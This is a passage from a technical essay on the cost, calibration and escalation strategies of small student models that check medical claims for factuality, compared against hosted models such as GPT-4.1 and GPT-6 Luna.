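Metronome's *OpenAI API* lists GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna has cost $0.20 and $1.20 since 30 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that this was a cut of roughly 80%, made as cheaper Chinese open-weight models put pressure on OpenAI. By October its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50, according to CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75, a promotional rate that will double on 1 January 2027, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026).

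To compare these with the students, suppose that a full check takes 3,000 input tokens, enough for eight PubMedQA passages and the instructions, and 200 output tokens for an answer with a rationale. The last column instead assumes the students' own format, with 1,024 tokens in and four out:

| Checker | Full check | Students' format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $0.0076 | $0.0021 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.0030 | $0.0008 |
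| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.0008 | $0.0002 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0004 | $0.0001 |
| Three students on a busy A100 | | $0.0004 |

Running GPT-6 Luna on all eight passages costs the same as running the students on about three. On the same short input, Luna costs a quarter as much as the students.

These estimates may be too low. The figure for GPT-4.1 is well under the $0.02 that Ji and colleagues report without a breakdown. If their calls used 2.6 times as many tokens as these estimates assume, GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.001 per claim. Models that reason before answering also use more output tokens, and Google Cloud bills reasoning as output. A thousand extra output tokens would add $0.0005 to a check by GPT-6 Luna. However, batch processing halves OpenAI's prices for work that can wait.

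Nobody seems to have measured how well GPT-6 Luna checks medical claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places GPT-6 Luna's predecessor at roughly the level of the earlier "nano" models. In the citation test by He and colleagues, GPT-5-nano outperformed all nine fine-tuned encoders, which is mildly encouraging. A developer should test a cheap hosted model on a few hundred human-labelled claims before training anything.

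Very small students are still cheaper than GPT-6 Luna. MiniCheck's student has about a thirtieth as many parameters as MedRAGChecker's three students combined. If cost scales with parameters, it would check a claim of the same length for around $0.000013, an eighth of Luna's price. A hospital might also run a student for reasons other than price. It may not be allowed to send patients' questions to an outside company, and a model on its own server doesn't change or disappear without notice.

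### Recovering the cost of training

If preparing the student costs $F$, and a check costs $c_S$ with the student and $c_T$ with the alternative, the student pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_T - c_S}$$

checks. Labelling 50,000 claims at $0.02 each costs $1,000. Measured against GPT-4.1 at the same price, the developer recovers this after $1{,}000 / 0.0196 \approx 51{,}000$ checks, or about 11,000 answers with 4.5 claims each. Using a newer teacher wouldn't necessarily raise the bill. At OpenAI's batch prices for GPT-6 Astra, $5 and $25 per million tokens, a full check also comes to $0.02.

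The break-even point moves a long way when the alternative is cheaper or the preparation costs more:

| Alternative to the three students | Checks needed to recover $1,000 | Checks needed to recover $11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 at $0.02 | 51,000 | 561,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.0030 | 385,000 | 4.2 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.00084 | 2.3 million | 25 million |
| GPT-6 Luna at $0.0004 | never | never |

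The last column adds a hypothetical $10,000 for staff time and human labels. Renting the card for training adds little, since ten hours at $4.32 an hour cost about $43. Min and colleagues' comparison of 13 sets of biographies needed nearly 200,000 checks. A project of that size would save enough compared with using GPT-4.1 to cover the labelling cost, but not the staff costs. A developer who uses the checker as a training signal might need tens of millions of checks, and a student model of MiniCheck's size makes the most sense for that use.

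### Sending back the uncertain claims

A developer doesn't have to choose one checker for every claim. With escalation, the student checks everything and the large model checks again the claims that the student is unsure of. If the student sends back a share $e$ of the claims, the average cost per claim is

$$c_S + e\,c_T$$

At MedRAGChecker's prices, escalating 10% of claims to GPT-4.1 costs $0.0004 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = \$0.0024$, about an eighth of the price of sending it everything. The large model accounts for 83% of that cost, so choosing well which claims to escalate saves more money than making the student faster. The same calculation applies if a cheap hosted model replaces the student.

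What escalation adds to accuracy depends only on the claims it sends:

$$\text{gain} = e \times (\text{teacher's accuracy} - \text{student's accuracy, both on the escalated claims})$$

Suppose the student is right on 85% of all claims and the teacher on 90%. Sending a random tenth of the claims to the teacher would raise overall accuracy by half a percentage point. If the student instead selects a tenth on which it is right 55% of the time and the teacher 75%, the gain is two points.

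The teacher can also overturn correct verdicts. Escalating only the 19 cases on which How2Judge and GPT-5 disagreed would have corrected 12 verdicts and made seven correct ones wrong.

The most detailed measurements come from a related task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, replace the student with short programs. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 Python functions that score a response on qualities such as coherence or specific detail, and their system, PAJAMA, keeps the 8 to 21 that do best on each dataset. PAJAMA estimates how reliable each program is, combines their votes into a probability, and escalates a pair when the probability is close to one half. The programs alone are right 78.1% of the time and judge about 440 pairs a second.

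The table shows the accuracy of the combined system, averaged over five datasets, for different shares sent to a language model:

| Language model | None | 13% | 32% | 42% | 61% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 78.1 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 70.1 | 54.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 78.1 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.1 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.1 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 87.7 |

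When the language model is about as good as the programs, accuracy peaks with 32% to 42% of pairs escalated, because each judge is better on some of the pairs. Escalating to a much weaker model only lowers accuracy. Escalating more pairs to a much stronger model always raises accuracy, but by less and less. Dividing the gains by the shares sent shows that Qwen2.5 14B is 21 points more accurate than the programs on the 13% of pairs they are least sure of, but only 5 points more accurate on the 39% they are most sure of.

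The programs' own probability was also hard to beat as a way of choosing which pairs to escalate. Huang and colleagues trained a separate encoder to pick them, but it barely outperformed random selection with 2,170 training examples and only about matched the programs' probability with 78,930. These results are encouraging for escalation, but they don't make programs a substitute for a factuality student, because code can measure the structure of a response much more easily than it can decide whether a passage supports a medical claim. Two of the five datasets also use GPT-4's labels as the correct answers.

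### Calibration and a threshold for each label

A student's confidence is calibrated if, among claims where it reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A single fitted temperature can correct the general over-confidence that hard labels cause, but the student may be more over-confident on some labels than on others. For example, it could report 90% confidence in all its "neutral" and "contradict" verdicts but be right on 90% of the "neutral" ones and only 60% of the "contradict" ones.

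The remedy is to fit a separate curve for each predicted label $y$, using human-checked claims:

$$r = \sigma(a_y s + b_y)$$

Here $s$ is the student's score for its verdict, $r$ is the estimated probability that the verdict is right, and $a_y$ and $b_y$ are fitted numbers. If the reference labels come from GPT-4.1, $r$ estimates the probability that GPT-4.1 would agree with the verdict. It therefore predicts whether escalation would change the verdict, but not necessarily whether the change would be an improvement.

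With calibrated values, the developer can work out where to set each threshold. Let a wrong verdict $y$ do harm worth $H_y$, and let the teacher be wrong on a share $u$ of such claims. Escalation reduces the expected harm by $H_y(1 - r - u)$ and costs $c_T$, so it is worthwhile when

$$r < 1 - u - \frac{c_T}{H_y}$$

For example, take $u = 0.05$, $c_T = \$0.02$ and some invented values for the harm:

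| Student's verdict | Result if it is wrong | Harm | Escalate if $r$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entail | A false claim reaches the reader | $10 | 0.95 |
| Contradict | The system deletes a sound claim | $0.50 | 0.91 |
| Neutral | The system runs an unnecessary search | $0.05 | 0.55 |

The teacher's error rate matters more than its price. If GPT-4.1 is wrong on 30% of the doubtful claims, the threshold for "entail" drops to 0.70, because a student that is already 75% sure is more likely to be right than the teacher. On MedRedQA, where GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agree on only a third of the claims, sending claims to either model might help very little.

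Checking a threshold can take hundreds of labelled claims. Suppose the developer wants the error rate among accepted "contradict" verdicts to be below 5%. To be 95% sure of this, people have to check at least 59 of those verdicts, even if they find no mistakes, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. For a limit of 1%, they have to check at least 299. If the student gives the label to one claim in 20, finding 59 examples at random means drawing about 1,200 claims, so sampling each label separately requires much less labelling. The developer should also use fresh claims for this check, since a threshold chosen because it did well on one sample will usually do a little worse on the next.

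### Learning how often to call the teacher

Ghari and colleagues take a different approach in Exp-Eval, their system for predicting human ratings. It doesn't look for doubtful items. It learns how often to call the teacher in general, and then mixes the teacher's rating with the student's. The probability of a call is

$$\psi = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{w_e}{w_e + w_m} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

where $w_e$ reflects how well the mixture has done so far, $w_m$ reflects how well the student has done alone, and $\epsilon$ (0.1 in their tests) keeps the system trying both. Whenever a human rating arrives, the system lowers each weight according to the size of the error.

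In the test on generated images, the student's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.315 and the teacher's was 0.257. The mixture of the two reached 0.336, so a weaker judge can still improve the result. But the mixture saved no calls to the teacher, which rated every image in that test, and people had to rate 10% of the images. On news summaries, mixing raised the two-billion-parameter student's correlation from 0.143 to 0.438, almost exactly the level of its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. The nine-billion-parameter student's correlation rose only from 0.480 to 0.486.

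The rule leaves out the teacher's price, an obvious gap if the aim is to save money. If the mixture is consistently better, even slightly, $\psi$ climbs towards 0.95. At MedRAGChecker's prices, a $\psi$ of 0.95 costs $0.0194 per claim, 3% less than using the teacher for everything. Adding a call's price to the mixture's error would correct this. The human ratings also take a lot of time. Annotators in the study by Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per claim, so rating 10% of 1,000 daily claims would take one person nearly seven hours.

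### Confident errors

Escalating only low-confidence claims misses those the student is sure of but wrong about. The aspirin claim, which scored 0.93, would have passed a threshold of 0.90. If a student accepts 10,000 claims with confidence above 0.95 and is wrong about 2% of them, 200 false claims pass, and no threshold below 0.95 would catch any of them.

Zhou and Lin measured how costly this can be in JuryProbe. Their three small judges first vote on a claim without any evidence, and escalation means giving the same judges a trusted reference text. In each test, half of 300 claims were true and half contained a wrong number:

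| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims needing a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the majority | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Escalate when the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| Escalate every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| Escalate everything | 0% | 100% | 300 |

Disagreement among the judges is used here like low confidence, and sending back the claims they disagreed on missed every false claim that all three accepted. Checking the accepted claims needed only 11 more references and caught them all. However, true claims rejected in the first vote are never rechecked. For a medical answer that may be acceptable, since deleting a sound sentence usually does less harm than keeping a dangerous one.

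The perfect scores depend on perfect references. Zhou and Lin repeated the test on scientific claims with a basic keyword search, which found evidence relevant to fewer than half of the false claims. Escalation still reduced false acceptances from 21% to about 2%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%. When retrieval is poor, the second check mostly rejects claims for which the search found no evidence. MedRAGChecker's students already read retrieved passages, so they may make confident errors less often than judges without evidence, but nobody has counted these errors.

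For a checker like MedRAGChecker, this suggests escalating some claims based on their content, regardless of the student's confidence. The system could send every accepted claim about a drug and a side effect to GPT-4.1. If those are 20% of all claims, the average cost is $0.0044. The second check should also include a new search, because GPT-4.1 judges only from the passages it receives.

People should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. If they find six mistakes in 300 verdicts, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%, though six examples are too few to fix the student.

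### Reading reliability from inside the model

A student's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict, may contain information about errors that its probabilities don't. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, look for it separately for each verdict. Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer just before the model answers. For each verdict $c$, they subtract the average for wrong judgements from the average for right ones:

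$$v_c = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{right}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{verdict } c,\ \text{wrong})$$

The reliability score of a new judgement is the cosine similarity between its $h$ and the $v_c$ for its verdict. Computing it needs no extra pass through the model. Each verdict has its own averages because, with pooled averages, the difference might partly reflect which verdict the model tends to get right rather than whether this judgement is right.

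The table gives ROC-AUC for telling right judgements from wrong ones, using Qwen3-8B. The audit is a private two-label task at Amazon, and the other task is comparing chatbot answers:

| Signal | Audit, before training | Audit, after training | Comparisons, before training | Comparisons, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.649 | 0.497 | 0.572 | 0.532 |
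| Probability of the verdict | 0.593 | 0.857 | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| VERA | 0.812 | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.726 |

Before a model is fine-tuned, its activations are clearly the best guide to which claims to escalate. Fine-tuning on the task removes nearly all of that advantage. A distilled student is already fine-tuned, so its ordinary label probabilities are probably good enough if the developer calibrates them. Asking it to state its confidence in words is close to useless. VERA looks more useful for an open model that a developer prompts without training. It doesn't work with hosted models, because developers can't access their activations.

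Xu and colleagues also use the score to update a judge as people check new cases. Each update penalises the judge for repeating an old mistake, and the penalty is up to five times stronger for the judgements that looked least reliable. Confident mistakes get the weakest penalty, which seems backwards. But the system also keeps the cases where the estimated reliability was furthest from the outcome, including the worst confident mistakes, and uses them in later updates.

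On the audit task, the important label is "critical". These are the shares of critical cases that the eight-billion-parameter judge found:

| Method | Earlier cases | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 85.8% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on each new batch | 72.5% | 57.6% |
| DPO on each new batch | 84.1% | 62.6% |
| VERA | 86.0% | 72.7% |

Ordinary updates made the judge miss more critical cases than no updates did, even on the newer data, though they reduced false alarms. Precision on the later cases, calculated from the F1 scores, rose from about 53% to 72%. F1 rose from 58.8 to 64.0, so a developer who tracked only F1 would not have noticed the additional missed cases. VERA's advantage is less certain than it looks because the sample is small. The percentages fit a total of 99 critical cases among the later ones, of which VERA found 72 and the judge without updates found 65.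 The updated judges also lost accuracy on the safety questions of a public benchmark.

### Recalibrating after deployment

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong without any change to the student. The simplest case is a change in how common each label is. If the share of label $k$ goes from $\pi_k$ to $\pi'_k$ while the claims within each label stay similar, the corrected probabilities are

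$$p'_k \propto p_k\,\frac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k}$$

Suppose the student learned from claims that were 15% entail, 80% neutral and 5% contradict, and then a worse answering model changes the mix to 20%, 60% and 20%:

| | Entail | Neutral | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrected for the new mix | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The claim now has a one-in-four chance of being a contradiction, and the student's own output gives no sign of it.

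To use the formula, the developer needs the new shares, but counting the student's labels gives the wrong ones. If the student finds 65% of contradictions and falsely flags 5% of other claims, it will flag 8% of all claims when 5% are contradictions, and 17% when 20% are. The developer can recover the true share by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In the second case, this gives $(0.17 - 0.05)/0.60 = 0.20$.

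None of this works when the topic changes, because the student's error rates change too. A student that learned from questions about common drugs may misread claims about gene therapy, and reweighting its probabilities cannot correct that. Refitting the calibration curves requires new human labels, and the student may also need new training data.

Zhou and Lin simulated such a change. They first tested their judges on false claims that contradict themselves. The judges rarely accepted these, so Zhou and Lin concluded that majority votes needed no second check. They then replaced those claims with other kinds of false claims. Once all had been replaced, the judges accepted 43% of claims with wrong numbers, 11% of those with wrong names and 20% of false scientific claims.

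A new test on 95 true and 95 false claims revealed the problem in all ten trials by that stage. Earlier, when a tenth of the false claims were of the new kind, it revealed the problem in nine of ten trials for wrong numbers, but in only three for wrong names and four for scientific claims. A developer who expects new topics should therefore draw extra samples from each one, because a general sample will contain too few of its claims.

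Changes to the system require the same check. A new search engine changes the evidence, a new answering model changes the claims, and a new version of the teacher may separate "neutral" from "contradict" differently. Updating the student changes its activations and probabilities, so Xu and colleagues periodically refit VERA's directions and calibration curves as the judge changes. They fit a curve for a verdict only when it has at least 20 checked judgements, including both right and wrong ones. At four minutes per claim, a test with 190 claims takes one person about 13 hours. At most hourly wages, that costs more than having GPT-4.1 check 10,000 claims.
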